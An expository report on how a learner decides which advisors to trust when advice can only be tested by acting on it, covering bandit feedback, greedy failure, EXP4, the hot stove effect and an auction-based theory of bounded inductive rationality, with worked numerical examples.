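# Learning which advisors to trust when testing advice means acting on it

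## Why some advice can only be checked by following it

Anyone who takes advice repeatedly must learn which advisors to trust. Computer scientists, statisticians and economists study a simple form of this problem. A learner (a person or a machine) receives recommendations from several advisors, acts, sees a result, and decides whom to follow next. An advisor can be a person, an AI system, a fixed rule or a hypothesis. The problem is fairly easy when each result shows how good every recommendation was. It becomes hard when the learner must carry out a recommendation to learn how good it is, because carrying out one usually rules out the others.

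Suppose a doctor consults two AI systems about a patient whose scan shows a brain aneurysm, a bulge in an artery, that has not burst. One system recommends an operation, and the other recommends leaving the aneurysm alone and repeating the scan later. If the doctor operates and the patient has a stroke, that counts against the advice to operate, but it does not show that the patient would have stayed well without surgery.

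AI systems do disagree in this way. Narayan, Mariajoseph and colleagues (2026), in *Inter-Model Variability of ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude in Treatment Recommendations*, gave the three systems identical descriptions of 67 real patients with aneurysms that had not burst. All three agreed on whether to treat in 54 cases and disagreed in 13. Each system was asked about each patient five times and gave the same answer every time in more than 80% of cases, so the disagreements were not just noise. Landon, Savage and colleagues (2025), in *Variation in Large Language Model Recommendations in Challenging Inpatient Management Scenarios*, asked six language models about four hospital decisions, and the models disagreed on all four. They split three against three on whether to restart a blood thinner after a stomach bleed.

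Neither group of researchers could establish which AI system was right. Narayan and colleagues compared the answers with the decisions of the hospital's specialist panel and with a published scoring system, but the panel and the scoring system often disagreed. In ten cases, all three AI systems recommended treatment while the panel chose observation. The panel had information that the written descriptions lacked, which explains its choice but doesn't show how those ten patients would have fared after treatment.

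### The contrast with weather forecasts

If one forecaster gives a 70% chance of rain tomorrow and another gives 20%, tomorrow's weather determines both scores, whichever forecast people act on. A common method, the Brier score, squares the difference between the forecast and the outcome, counting rain as 1 and no rain as 0. If it rains, the 70% forecast gets a penalty of 0.09 and the 20% forecast gets 0.64.

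Meteorologists routinely test forecasts without anyone having to act on them. *WeatherNext 3* (2026) compares rival AI weather models over the same six weeks of July and August 2026, partly against measurements from weather stations and rain gauges. In a contest run by the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF), 42 teams submitted forecasts every week and received a score for each. ECMWF's *Newsletter #187* compares a physics-based system with a machine-learning one over the same seven months.

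The method requires that the forecast not influence the event. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij, 2025) traces this condition to a 1956 paper. A forecast of rising Covid infections may lead a government to impose distancing, after which infections stay low and the forecast looks wrong. Advice breaks the condition because its purpose is to change what somebody does.

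One remedy is to forecast conditionally, saying what will happen if the government acts and if it does not. A recommendation with a stated benefit is roughly half of such a forecast ("if you operate, the patient will do well"). But Boeken and colleagues distinguish being correct about the actions people may take after hearing the forecast from being correct about the actions they will then never take, and observation can check only the first.

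### The repeated advice problem

Each round of the problem runs as follows.

1. Every advisor recommends an action. Some also make a promise, which is a figure for the reward that the action will bring.
2. The learner chooses one action.
3. The learner receives the reward of that action.
4. The learner revises its trust in the advisors, and the next round begins.

This report takes the words "recommendation" and "promise" from *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* (Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer, 2023), which applies them to hypotheses about how an agent should act. In that theory, as here, a round tests an advisor only if the learner does what that advisor recommends. One action can test several advisors at once. In the 54 cases where the three AI systems agreed, any outcome would have tested all of them equally and given the doctor no reason to prefer one to another. Only the 13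 disagreements could give the doctor such a reason, and in each of those the doctor could test only one side.

How hard the problem is depends on what the learner sees in step 3. Slivkins (2019), in *Introduction to Multi-Armed Bandits*, illustrates the possibilities with three businesses:

- An investor who buys one stock each morning can look up in the evening how every other stock did. This is full feedback: the learner sees what each available action would have paid.
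- A news website that shows a visitor one headline learns whether the visitor clicked on it, and nothing about the headlines it did not show. This is bandit feedback: the learner sees only what the chosen action paid. The name comes from "one-armed bandit", an old term for a slot machine, because a gambler facing a row of machines learns about a machine only by playing it.
- A shop that sells a song at one price learns that the same customer would also have bought it at any lower price. Feedback of this sort falls between the other two.

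The doctor has bandit feedback. So does a bank, which must grant a loan to see whether the borrower repays. Wei (2020) calls this gap in the data "selective labels" in *Optimal Policies for the Homogeneous Selective Labels Problem*.

To compare ways of learning, theorists measure regret: how much less the learner earned than it would have earned under some comparison policy, usually that of following the best single advisor throughout. Let M be the average reward from the best advisor's recommendations, and let m₁, m₂ and so on be the average rewards of the actions that the learner chose in rounds 1, 2 and onwards. Regret after T rounds is then

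R(T) = (M − m₁) + (M − m₂) + … + (M − m_T).

A learning rule is "no-regret" if R(T) divided by T approaches zero as the number of rounds grows. Such a rule may make many mistakes, but their share of its decisions shrinks towards zero. An analyst who knows M can calculate regret, but a learner with bandit feedback does not know M, so it can go on losing without noticing. Oesterheld and colleagues go further and leave the rewards of untaken actions undefined, so their standard of good learning has to rest on the rewards the learner received.

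### Two advisors, worked through

Suppose two advisors always recommend different actions. Following advisor A always gives a reward of 0.5. Following advisor B gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.7 and nothing otherwise, an average of 0.7. The learner knows none of this. It tries each advisor once, then always follows the one with the higher average reward so far. Computer scientists call this kind of rule "greedy".

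In 30% of cases, B's first recommendation yields nothing. B's average is then 0 and A's is 0.5, so the learner turns to A. A keeps yielding 0.5, but following A reveals nothing about B, so B's average stays at 0 and the learner never returns to it. The learner gets 0.2 less per round on average than it would by following B. Over 1,000 rounds, it misses out on about 200 of the roughly 700 units B would have brought.

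If the first test of B gives a reward of 1, the learner keeps following B, but later failures can still bring B's average below 0.5, and the learner then leaves B and does not return. Overall, the learner eventually abandons B, the better advisor, with probability 3/7 (about 43%) if it stays with B when the averages are tied, or 60% if it breaks ties in favour of A.

With full feedback, the unlucky learner would recover quickly. It would follow A for a while, but it would also see the rewards that B's recommendations would have earned, and B's average reward would overtake A's after an expected five more rounds. Foster and Rakhlin (2023) use a nearly identical example in *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Interactive Decision Making*, where one option always gives a reward of 1/2 and the other gives a reward of 1 with probability 3/4. They also conclude that the greedy learner fails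 because it sees only part of the feedback, and that making decisions in sequence would not alone cause the failure.

The learner needs to follow an advisor that does not currently look best in some rounds. Exploration means choosing an action for what the learner might learn from it, and exploitation means choosing the action that looks best on present evidence. Every decision does some of both, but the two conflict because testing a poor advisor brings poor rewards in that round. The simplest compromise, which Slivkins calls "explore-first", tests each advisor a fixed number of times and then commits to the one with the higher average reward. For advisors A and B over 1,000 rounds, the expected losses are as follows.

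| Tests of each advisor | Chance of committing to A | Loss while testing A | Expected loss afterwards | Total expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 0.2 | 59.9 | 60.1 |
| 5 | 16.3% | 1.0 | 32.3 | 33.3 |
| 25 | 1.75% | 5.0 | 3.3 | 8.3 |
| 100 | under 0.01% | 20.0 | under 0.1 | 20.0 |

Too little testing leaves the learner exposed to bad luck, and too much wastes rounds on A. The learner cannot use such a table to find the best number of tests, because building the table requires the payoffs it is trying to learn. Slivkins therefore sets the number from the length of the task alone, at roughly T^(2/3) tests of each advisor, multiplied by a slowly growing factor, or about 190 tests each for 1,000 rounds. This is far more than A and B require, but the rule must also work for advisors who are much harder to tell apart. Regret then grows no faster than about T^(2/3), so the rule is no-regret.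 The greedy learner's expected regret grows in proportion to T, so its average loss per round does not shrink toward zero. Rules that handle many advisors and waste fewer tests build on the same idea.

The same failure can occur outside this small example, in which a single unlucky draw decides so much. *Greedy Algorithm for Structured Bandits*, a 2025 paper on when greedy learning works, shows how a greedy learner can get stuck on the worse option even when that option's payoffs are random too.

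The proof in *Greedy Algorithm for Structured Bandits* (2025) requires both that early samples mislead the learner about the other options and that the worse option's own average then stays close to its true value. We would expect the second condition to hold for an option the learner keeps choosing. The learner therefore stays with a mediocre advisor partly because it knows accurately how good that advisor is.

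It also doesn't help much if people explore a little for their own benefit. *Bandit Social Learning with Exploration Episodes* (Banihashem, Collina and Slivkins, 2026) models a stream of users who each see all earlier results, make a few decisions, and then leave. One motivating case is people who try several ways of prompting an AI system and share what worked. Each user has some reason to experiment early and use what they learn in their later decisions, but no reason to experiment for the benefit of later users. In the main model, which has two options and a small cost for each try, there is a positive probability that the users as a group give up on the better option, for any fixed number of decisions per user. Greedy learning does succeed in some special settings, such as when payoffs never vary, so that one try of each option reveals its payoff.

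### Overrated and underrated advisors

Advisor B's rating is too low. A rating that is too high is easier to correct, because the learner follows the advisor and sees the results. Suppose that Advisor C promises 0.9 and delivers 0.4, and that the learner believes the promise. The learner follows C, so every round tests the promise, and the shortfall soon becomes plain. Now suppose that Advisor D's recommendations are worth 0.6, but the learner has come to think they are worth 0.4, and a sure 0.5 is available elsewhere. The learner has no reason to follow D, and so never collects the evidence that would correct the mistake.

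Denrell and March (2001), in *Adaptation as Information Restriction*, named this asymmetry the "hot stove effect". They proposed that ordinary learning from experience could lead people and organisations to avoid risk and resist change, behaviour usually attributed to their character or culture.

The effect can appear even when the learner doesn't drop an advisor entirely. In *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs*, Denrell (2024) describes a learner who twice samples an option whose payoffs have a true mean of zero and a standard deviation of 1. If the average of the two samples is positive, the learner takes ten more; if it is negative, the learner takes only one more. The expected final average is −0.141, and about 59% of learners end up below zero. This happens because the extra samples dilute a positive initial average more than a negative one. On average, ten new samples shrink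 an initial average of +1 to about 1/6, while one new sample shrinks an initial average of −1 only to −2/3.

The learner correctly takes a plain average of the data, but bias arises because early results determine how much more data the learner collects. The bias fades with enough samples. Denrell also considers Bayesian learners, who start from a stated prior belief and give each sample its proper weight. Their beliefs are right on average across learners, yet when the prior and the payoffs both follow a bell curve, most of these learners still end up with estimates below the prior's average. The direction of the error depends on how the learner samples. A learner who took more samples of disappointing options would tend to overrate them.

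A learner can do well by erring on the high side, because acting on an overestimate leads to its correction. Foster and Rakhlin describe a family of rules built on "optimism in the face of uncertainty". For each action, the learner keeps a range of values that the evidence still allows, then picks the action with the highest upper limit. The learner loses little if that action is good, and if it is poor, the result narrows the range, so the learner can repeat the mistake only a limited number of times. Caution does not prompt this correction, and *Bandit Social Learning* (2023) finds pessimism under uncertainty unproductive for exploration.

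This kind of optimism suits settings where a bad test means only one poor round. But some tests do irreversible harm, as a needless brain operation can. Some advisors choose their recommendations strategically, to gain influence over the learner or to exploit trust once they have it. Others overclaim, and a learner drawn to high promises gets a poor result from each test that exposes them.

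## Judging several advisors from one outcome

One action can test several advisors at once, so a learner with a hundred advisors does not need a hundred separate tests. It must decide from a single reward how much trust each advisor gains or loses. Computer scientists call this problem "bandits with expert advice". *The Nonstochastic Multiarmed Bandit Problem* (Auer, Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues, 2002) sets it out and presents a method called EXP4, short for "exponential-weight algorithm for exploration and exploitation using expert advice".

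EXP4 allows any sequence of rewards between 0 and 1, so an action need not have a fixed average reward. Auer and colleagues had in mind tasks such as routing data through a network, where delays may follow no stable pattern. They compare the learner with the advisor whose recommendations would have earned the most over the same sequence of rewards.

### One round of EXP4

The learner starts by giving every advisor a weight of 1. Each round then runs as follows.

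1. Each advisor recommends an action. An advisor may also split its recommendation, for example 80% for one action and 20% for another.
2. The learner gives each action a probability equal to the share of the total weight behind it. In the original version, the learner also reserves a small probability for picking any action at random.
3. The learner draws an action with these probabilities, carries it out and sees the reward.
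4. The learner divides the reward by the probability it had given to that action. Each advisor who recommended the action receives the result as a credit, and the other advisors receive zero. An advisor who split its recommendation receives a proportionate part.
5. The learner multiplies each advisor's weight by e^(η × credit). Here e is about 2.718, and η (eta) is the learning rate, a small number that controls how fast trust changes.

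Suppose three advisors have equal weight, two recommend action A and one recommends action B. Ignoring the reserved probability, the learner picks A with probability 2/3 and B with probability 1/3. If it picks A and the reward is 1, the two advisors who recommended A each receive a credit of 1 ÷ 2/3 = 1.5. If it picks B and the reward is 1, the advisor who recommended B receives a credit of 1 ÷ 1/3 = 3.

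With η at 0.1, a credit of 1.5 raises the weight of each of A's backers from 1 to about 1.16. The next time the advisors split the same way, the learner picks A with probability 69.9% instead of 66.7%. If B's backer instead receives a credit of 3, its weight rises from 1 to about 1.35, and B's probability rises from 33.3% to 40.3%.

B's bigger credit only makes up for its fewer tests and isn't a bonus for disagreeing with the majority. If both actions would have given a reward of 1, the credits are as follows.

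| Action drawn | Probability | Credit to each backer of A | Credit to the backer of B |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2/3 | 1.5 | 0 |
| B | 1/3 | 0 | 3 |
| Average credit | | 1 | 1 |

The same holds for any reward x and any probability p above zero. The credit is x/p with probability p and zero otherwise, so its average is p × x/p = x. Statisticians call this technique inverse-probability weighting. On average, each advisor gets the credit it would have received under full feedback.

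A single credit can still be far from the average. When the reward is 1, the credit for an action chosen with probability p has a variance of 1/p − 1, which is 0.5 for A's backers and 2 for B's. For an action with a probability of 1%, the variance is 99, because its backers receive a credit of 100 in one round out of 100 on average and nothing in the others. One lucky draw can therefore greatly raise a poor advisor's standing.

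The reserved probability limits these jumps, because no action's probability can fall below a set floor. Auer and colleagues also wanted it because the learner might otherwise abandon an action after poor early rewards, as the greedy learner abandoned advisor B, and miss any later improvement.

The survey *Regret Analysis of Stochastic and Nonstochastic Multi-armed Bandit Problems* (2012) gives a version that needs no reserve. The learner tracks losses (1 minus the reward) instead of rewards, and lowers each advisor's weight based on the advisor's estimated loss. Whenever the result is less than perfect, only the advisors the learner followed lose weight. The other advisors' share of the total weight therefore grows until the learner tries them again.

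### What EXP4 guarantees

EXP4's expected regret is at most of the order of √(TK ln N), where T is the number of rounds, K the number of actions and N the number of advisors. For 10,000 rounds, two actions and 100 advisors, this is about 300, ignoring constant factors. A learner that treated each advisor as a separate slot machine, and so learned nothing about the others from testing one, would have regret of the order of √(TN), or about 1,000.

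The gap widens as advisors are added. With a million advisors, the EXP4 figure rises only to about 530, while the figure for separate tests rises to 100,000. The latter is no guarantee, since a learner can lose at most 10,000 in 10,000 rounds. Under full feedback, the figure for 100 advisors is √(T ln N), or about 215. Seeing one outcome instead of both therefore raises the guaranteed limit by a factor of about 1.4 when there are only two actions.

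The proof in the 2012 survey uses the version with losses. It begins with an inequality that holds for exponential weights whatever the estimated losses are. The total weight shrinks as the learner's estimated losses mount, but it can never be smaller than the weight of the best advisor. Comparing the two gives

(learner's estimated loss) − (best advisor's estimated loss) ≤ (ln N)/η + (η/2) × Q.

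Q is the weighted average of the advisors' squared estimated losses, summed over all rounds. Because the estimates are right on average, taking expectations turns the left side into the expected regret.

The last step is to bound Q. Suppose each advisor recommends a single action. When the learner draws an action that had probability p, the advisors who recommended it each get an estimated loss of at most 1/p, and the square of that loss is at most 1/p². Those advisors hold a share p of the weight, so the round adds at most p × 1/p² = 1/p to Q. This happens with probability p, so each action adds at most 1 on average, and K actions add at most K per round. This bound does not depend on the number of advisors, because advisors who recommend the same action share one estimate.

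Expected regret is therefore at most (ln N)/η + ηKT/2. The first term is the regret from learning slowly, and the second is the regret from reacting to noise. Setting η to √(2 ln N / (KT)) balances them and gives a limit of √(2TK ln N). In the example, η is about 0.021 and the limit is about 430, or 0.043 per round. If T is not known in advance, the learner can lower η as the rounds go by, but the limit is then about 1.4 times as large.

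The ln N comes from the equal starting weights. *Importance Sampling in Expensive Finite-Sum Optimization via Contextual Bandit Methods* (2026), which applies EXP4 to an optimisation problem, points out that a learner with prior views about the advisors can start from unequal weights. If the advisor who turns out best starts with a share q of the total weight, ln(1/q) replaces ln N in the inequality. Unequal weights therefore shorten the learning if they give that advisor more than an equal share, and lengthen it if they give less.

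These limits all apply to regret averaged over the learner's random draws, and a single run can do worse. A variant called EXP4.P keeps regret to the order of √(TK ln(N/δ)) with probability at least 1 − δ, where the learner chooses δ. Another variant, EXP4-IX, adds a small number to the probability before dividing, which reduces the largest estimates but introduces a slight bias. *Explore no more* (2015) proves a high-probability limit for EXP4-IX with a leading constant of 2√2, which is twice the constant in EXP4's limit on average regret. The best earlier constant for a high-probability limit was 6.

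EXP4's guarantee holds even for the worst possible sequence of rewards, but many real sequences are easier. *Information Capacity Regret Bounds for Bandits with Mediator Feedback* (2024) describes methods whose regret grows roughly as a power of log T when rewards have stable averages. The methods are still no-regret when the averages are not stable.

### Advisors who mostly agree

The worst case for EXP4 has advisors who disagree all the time, and advisors with similar views are easier to handle. McMahan and Streeter, in *Tighter Bounds for Multi-Armed Bandits with Expert Advice*, replaced K in the guarantee with a measure of how much the recommendations differ, but it never falls below 1, even for identical advisors. Eldowa, Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues (2023), in *Information-Theoretic Regret Bounds for Bandits with Fixed Expert Advice*, found a measure that can fall to zero when the advisors'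 recommendations are known and never change. It is the sum, over all actions, of the difference between the highest and lowest probability that any advisor gives the action.

Suppose three advisors recommend operating with probabilities of 50%, 52% and 55%, and otherwise recommend waiting. Their probabilities differ by at most 0.05 for each action, so the measure is 0.10 instead of K = 2. Over 10,000 rounds, the limit on regret falls from about 210 to about 47. Similar advisors earn similar rewards, but that alone would only limit the loss to 0.05 per round, or 500 in total. The limit of 47 is tighter because the learner can use each outcome to judge all three advisors at once, and the noise in their estimated losses largely cancels when the learner compares them.

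The measure can miss another kind of agreement. Suppose each of ten advisors rules out a different one of ten actions and spreads its recommendation evenly over the other nine. Any two advisors agree closely, yet the measure is 10/9, because for every action there is an advisor who gives it zero probability. A different measure, from *Information Capacity Regret Bounds for Bandits with Mediator Feedback*, is 1/9 here. It also allows recommendations to change from round to round.

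When every advisor names a single action, this newer measure is one less than the number of different actions recommended in that round. For the three AI systems and 67 aneurysm patients described earlier, it is 0 for each of the 54 patients on whom the systems agreed and 1 for each of the other 13, so the total is 13. This total replaces K × T = 134 in EXP4's guarantee.

*Improved Regret Bounds for Bandits with Expert Advice* (Cesa-Bianchi, Eldowa and colleagues, 2024) combined this measure with an older improvement. In 2014, Satyen Kale showed that a modified method could reduce ln N to roughly ln(N/K). The change matters when there are nearly as many actions as advisors. For N = 100 advisors and K = 50 actions, ln N is 4.6 and ln(N/K) is 0.7.

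These refinements concern how fast regret grows, and their constants are large. For 10,000 rounds, two actions and 100 advisors, the worst-case limit on regret that Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues prove for Kale's approach is about 1,130, compared with 430 for plain EXP4. Their agreement-based limit has a constant of about 103. If the advisors recommend two different actions in every round, that limit exceeds 26,000, more than twice the most the learner could lose. These proofs therefore give a learner with few actions and a few thousand decisions little reason to switch from EXP4.

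### Reading the advice before or after choosing

A doctor can run EXP4 or Kale's method without reading every advisor's recommendation before acting. In the restricted version that Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues studied, the doctor picks an advisor without seeing any advice, takes the action that advisor recommends, and only afterwards finds out which other advisors had given that action some probability. This is enough information for either method, because the doctor can still add up the weight behind the action.

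They proved that every learner in the restricted version has worst-case regret of at least order √(TK ln(N/K)), and conjectured that the same limit holds for a learner that reads all the advice first. Chase, Ito and Mehalel (2025) proved this conjecture in *A Tight Lower Bound for Non-stochastic Multi-armed Bandits with Expert Advice*. Kale's method already achieves regret of this order, so no method can improve on its worst-case growth, and reading the advice first reduces worst-case regret by at most a constant factor.

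The proof constructs a hard case in which the advisors are divided into about K/2 panels, each discussing its own pair of actions. In every round, one action in each pair is right and the other is wrong, so trying either one reveals which members of that panel were right. One advisor is right with probability 1/2 + ε, where ε is small, and all the others guess at random.

With n advisors on a panel, the learner needs about (ln n)/ε² rounds to tell whether the good advisor is among them. The learner finds out nothing about the other panels in those rounds, so searching them all takes about K/2 times as long. If ε is about √(K ln(N/K)/T), the search takes longer than the T rounds available. The learner then loses about ε per round, or about √(TK ln(N/K)) in total.

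The proof confirms that one outcome can test many advisors only if they are advising on the same actions. It relies on an opponent who watches the learner and gives a panel new recommendations only after the learner has tried one of that panel's actions. Chase and colleagues conjecture, but do not prove, that the result also holds when the opponent must fix everything in advance.

### Judging advice by what the learner already knows

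EXP4 works without any knowledge of the task, so rewards are its only evidence about an advisor. A learner that understands the task can also judge advice without following it. For example, a driver who sees a wall ahead can doubt a passenger who says "straight on" without first driving into the wall.

Asmar and Kochenderfer (2025), in *Learning to Trust*, build such a learner for a single advisor, which they call a suggester. The learner knows the rules of its environment and the value of each action in each situation, but is unsure which situation it is in. It assumes that the advisor recommends an action with probability proportional to e^(λ × value), where λ (lambda) is the advisor's reliability. If three actions are worth 5, 4 and 3, an advisor with λ = 0 picks each a third of the time. With λ = 1 the probabilities are about 67%, 24% and 9%, and with λ = 5 the advisor picks the best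 action more than 99% of the time.

The learner starts with a probability for each of several values of λ and updates these probabilities by Bayes' rule. Suppose it knows the situation and thinks λ = 0 and λ = 5 are equally likely. If the advisor recommends the best action, the probability of λ = 5 rises from 50% to about 75%. If the advisor recommends the worst action, the probability falls to about 0.01%. When the learner is also uncertain about the situation, it updates its beliefs about both together, so it can also learn about the situation from a trusted advisor's recommendation. It bases these updates on the recommendations and its own observations of its surroundings, and doesn't use rewards or whether it followed the advice.

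Asmar and Kochenderfer tested this in two standard simulations. In Tag, a robot chases a target that it usually cannot see. In RockSample, a rover must find out which rocks are worth collecting. In Tag, the robot without advice scored −10.7 per trial. When a weak advisor (λ = 1) made a recommendation at every step, robots that did not account for its reliability did worse, scoring between −13.7 and −12.7. The robot that learned the advisor's reliability scored −8.0, the same as a robot that knew it from the start.

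The robot was then allowed to decide when to ask for advice, with a penalty for asking. The table gives the average score per trial in Tag, with the number of requests in brackets. Without advice, the robot scored −10.77.

| Advisor's reliability | Robot that assumes λ = 5 | Robot that learns λ |
|---|---|---|
| λ = 0 (random) | −15.01 (21.6) | −11.28 (0.3) |
| λ = 1 | −11.74 (9.2) | −11.01 (5.3) |
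| λ = 2 | −9.41 (5.7) | −9.13 (4.5) |
| λ = 10 | −7.05 (3.2) | −7.06 (3.0) |

The learning robot soon stopped asking a useless advisor and kept asking a good one. With the two poorest advisors, it still did slightly worse than if it had never asked, because it had to request advice to learn how poor they were.

In one version of RockSample, each request for advice lost the rover 1 point, and the learning rover never asked, however good the advisor was. Asmar and Kochenderfer consider this rational, given the penalty and what the rover believed at the start. But with the best advisor, a rover that assumed λ = 5 asked two or three times per trial and scored 11.8, against 10.2 without advice. Like the learner who underrates advisor D, the learning rover expected too little from the advice to give up a point to test it.

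An advisor's reliability can also change. When Asmar and Kochenderfer varied it during a run, the learner adapted faster if it assumed a 5% chance of a change at every step. That assumption does some harm when the advisor is stable, because the learner keeps discounting what it has learned. In the test with a random advisor, it raised the number of requests from 0.3 to 5.8 per trial. Auer and colleagues use a similar method when the best action changes over time. In each round, their learner gives every action a small share of the total weight, so an action that did badly in the past can regain weight quickly.

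All of these advisors were simulated, and most chose their recommendations by the same formula that the learner assumed. In one test, the advisor instead followed a crude rule, giving a direction only when the target was near certain walls, and the learning robot still scored about −7.4. That is encouraging, but in every test the advisor shared the learner's goal and the learner's model of the task was correct. If the model were wrong, correct advice could lead such a learner to distrust the advisor.

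### What the guarantees assume

EXP4 can do without a model only if the learner draws its actions at random, using the same probabilities it later divides rewards by. Suppose half of a doctor's patients are strong and half are frail, and advisor B always recommends an operation that gives a reward of 1 for strong patients and 0 for frail ones. B's true average is 0.5. The doctor follows B for two-thirds of the strong patients and none of the frail ones, or one-third of all patients. If the doctor divides by one-third, B's average credit is 1/2 × 2/3 × 3 = 1, twice its true average. People who choose by judgement and reconstruct the probabilities afterwards can easily make this mistake.

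Rewards must also lie within a known range. Auer and colleagues show that the limit on regret grows in proportion to that range. If the worst reward drops from 0 to −100 and the best stays at 1, the limit over the same 10,000 rounds rises from 430 to about 43,000. Such a guarantee is of little use when the harm can't be undone.

Finally, Auer and colleagues fix all rewards before the first round, so the learner's actions can't change later rewards. They state that their results extend to an opponent who sets each round's rewards after seeing the learner's earlier choices, and the 2012 survey also lets the advisors react to those choices. But regret then loses much of its meaning, because it compares the learner with what the best advisor's recommendations would have earned in the situations the learner's own choices created. Suppose a course of treatment works only when a doctor keeps to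 it for ten rounds. If the doctor switches advisors every few rounds, the advisor who recommends it earns nothing, and the doctor's regret can be close to zero even though following that advisor from the start would have gone far better.

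## Holding advisors to their promises

EXP4 needs random draws to estimate what each advisor's recommendations would have earned. Oesterheld and colleagues avoid that estimate in their theory by requiring advisors to promise a reward between 0 and 1 with every recommendation. When the learner follows a recommendation, it compares the reward it receives with the promise.

### Why the learner needs promises

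A simpler learner might follow whichever advisor has the highest average reward. This applies what psychologists call the law of effect, the idea that people and animals repeat what has brought them satisfaction. The approach can fail when some rounds offer better choices than others.

Suppose the learner picks a number from a short list each round and receives that number as its reward. One advisor, the maximiser, always recommends the highest number. Another, the satisficer, recommends the lowest number above 0.5, or the highest number if none is above 0.5. Half of the lists are poor, containing 0.2 and 0.4, and the other half are rich, containing 0.6 and 0.9. If the learner happens to test the maximiser only on poor lists and the satisficer only on rich ones, the maximiser averages 0.4 and the satisficer 0.6, so the learner prefers the satisficer even though it is the worse advisor.

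Choosing the tests at random would remove this bias, as it does in a clinical trial. A fixed timetable would not reliably remove it, because Oesterheld and colleagues point out that every timetable samples some sequence of rounds unfairly. Promises solve the problem without random draws. If the maximiser promises 0.4 on poor lists and 0.9 on rich ones, it keeps its promise in every test, whichever rounds the learner chooses. On a rich list it promises 0.9 against the satisficer's 0.6, and it has not failed any earlier test.

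### The two requirements

In each round the learner also gives its own estimate of the reward from the action it is about to take. A learner is a "boundedly rational inductive agent" if it meets two requirements, called no overestimation and coverage.

No overestimation means that the learner's estimates are not too high on average in the long run. As T grows, the average of estimate minus reward over the first T rounds must fall to zero or stay below it.

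The learner "rejects" an advisor in any round where the advisor promises more than the learner's estimate. The advisor's record is the sum, over all its tests, of the reward received minus the reward promised. Coverage lets the learner reject each advisor a limited number of times without any reason. If the learner keeps rejecting an advisor forever, it must also keep testing that advisor, and the advisor's record must fall without limit.

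A learner can meet either requirement alone while choosing badly. If it always estimates 1, it satisfies coverage, because no advisor can promise more and so it never rejects one. If it always takes the worst action and correctly expects a poor reward, it never overestimates. Together, the requirements force the learner to raise its estimate to match any promise that advisors reliably keep, and then to earn what it has estimated.

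### The auction

Oesterheld and colleagues show how to build such a learner by holding an auction in every round. Each advisor has some wealth, which is only a bookkeeping figure.

1. Each advisor bids the reward it promises, or its entire wealth if that is less.
2. The learner follows the highest bidder's recommendation and takes the winning bid as its own estimate.
3. The winner pays its bid and receives an amount equal to the reward.
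4. Every advisor receives a small allowance. In round n, the advisor in place i on the learner's list might receive 1/(n × i²).

Suppose Advisor C from earlier, who promises 0.9 and delivers 0.4, competes with Advisor D, who promises 0.6 and delivers it. Each starts with a wealth of 1, and we ignore the allowance for now. In round 1, C wins with a bid of 0.9, pays 0.9 and receives 0.4, which leaves it with 0.5. In round 2, C can bid only 0.5, so D wins with 0.6. D pays 0.6 and receives 0.6, so it can keep outbidding C indefinitely, and C is tested only once.

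Without an allowance, the learner would never return to C. That would be fine in C's case, but excluding an advisor that had merely been unlucky would be a mistake. Advisor B, whose recommendations are worth 0.7 on average, might promise 0.65 and deliver nothing on its first test. Its wealth would drop to 0.35, and from then on the learner would choose Advisor A, which reliably delivers 0.5. The greedy learner stopped using B for good in the same way. The allowance gradually raises B's wealth above 0.5, so the learner tests B again.

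C also gets more chances. If D is first on the list and C is second, C receives 1/(4n) in round n. C then wins the following rounds among the first hundred.

| Round | C's winning bid | Reward | C's wealth afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.900 | 0.4 | 0.750 |
| 2 | 0.750 | 0.4 | 0.525 |
| 4 | 0.608 | 0.4 | 0.463 |
| 9 | 0.621 | 0.4 | 0.428 |
| 20 | 0.607 | 0.4 | 0.413 |
| 44 | 0.601 | 0.4 | 0.406 |
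| 98 | 0.602 | 0.4 | 0.403 |

The early allowances are large enough for C to get a second test immediately. After that, C spends all its wealth whenever it wins, gets 0.4 back and has to save about 0.2 before it can outbid D again. Between rounds n and m, C's allowance adds up to about ln(m/n)/4. This reaches 0.2 when m is about 2.2 times n, so each gap between tests is about 2.2 times as long as the one before. C gets 9 tests in the first 1,000 rounds and 18 in the first million. Each test earns the learner 0.2 less than following D would have, so retesting C loses the learner only 3.6 in total over a million rounds.

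### Why the auction meets both requirements

The learner overestimates when a winning bid exceeds the reward, and the winner loses the difference from its wealth. No advisor can bid more than it has and no reward is negative, so wealth never falls below zero. The total overestimate therefore can't exceed the wealth the learner has handed out. In the published construction, advisors start with nothing, so that wealth is the sum of their allowances. If advisor i receives 1/(n × i²) in round n, the allowances for that round add up to about 1.64/n, even with infinitely many advisors. Over 10,000 rounds the total is about 16, which limits the average overestimate to about 0.0016 per round.

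Coverage means that every advisor that keeps promising more than the learner's estimate gets infinitely many tests. Suppose such an advisor stops winning auctions. It still receives its allowance, and the series 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … grows without limit, so its wealth eventually passes 1 and no longer restricts its bids. The next time it promises more than the highest bid, it must win, which contradicts the assumption.

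The advisor's record must also be poor enough to justify the rejections. Its wealth is at least its total allowance plus its record. Whenever the learner rejects the advisor, the advisor's wealth is below its promise, and so below 1. Its record is therefore below 1 minus its total allowance, a bound that falls without limit as the allowance grows.

Both halves of the argument depend on how fast the allowance shrinks. If it stayed constant, bad advisors would keep returning at a steady rate and the learner would go on overestimating. If it shrank like 1/n², each advisor's total allowance would be finite, and an unlucky advisor could run out of chances.

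The learner must be able to do all this with limited computing power. It can do so by starting to pay an advisor only when the round number exceeds the advisor's place on the list, so that it deals with a finite number of advisors at any time. Running those advisors and finding the highest bid takes only slightly longer than running the slowest kind of advisor it considers, by a factor that can grow as slowly as one likes.

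Oesterheld and colleagues also prove that no learner can cover every advisor that is as computationally powerful as itself, except in trivial cases where the learner has no real choice or already expects the highest possible reward. If the learner were no more complex than its advisors, one possible advisor could simulate the learner, recommend an action the learner was not going to take, and promise a reward of 1. The learner would keep rejecting this advisor without ever testing it, which violates coverage.

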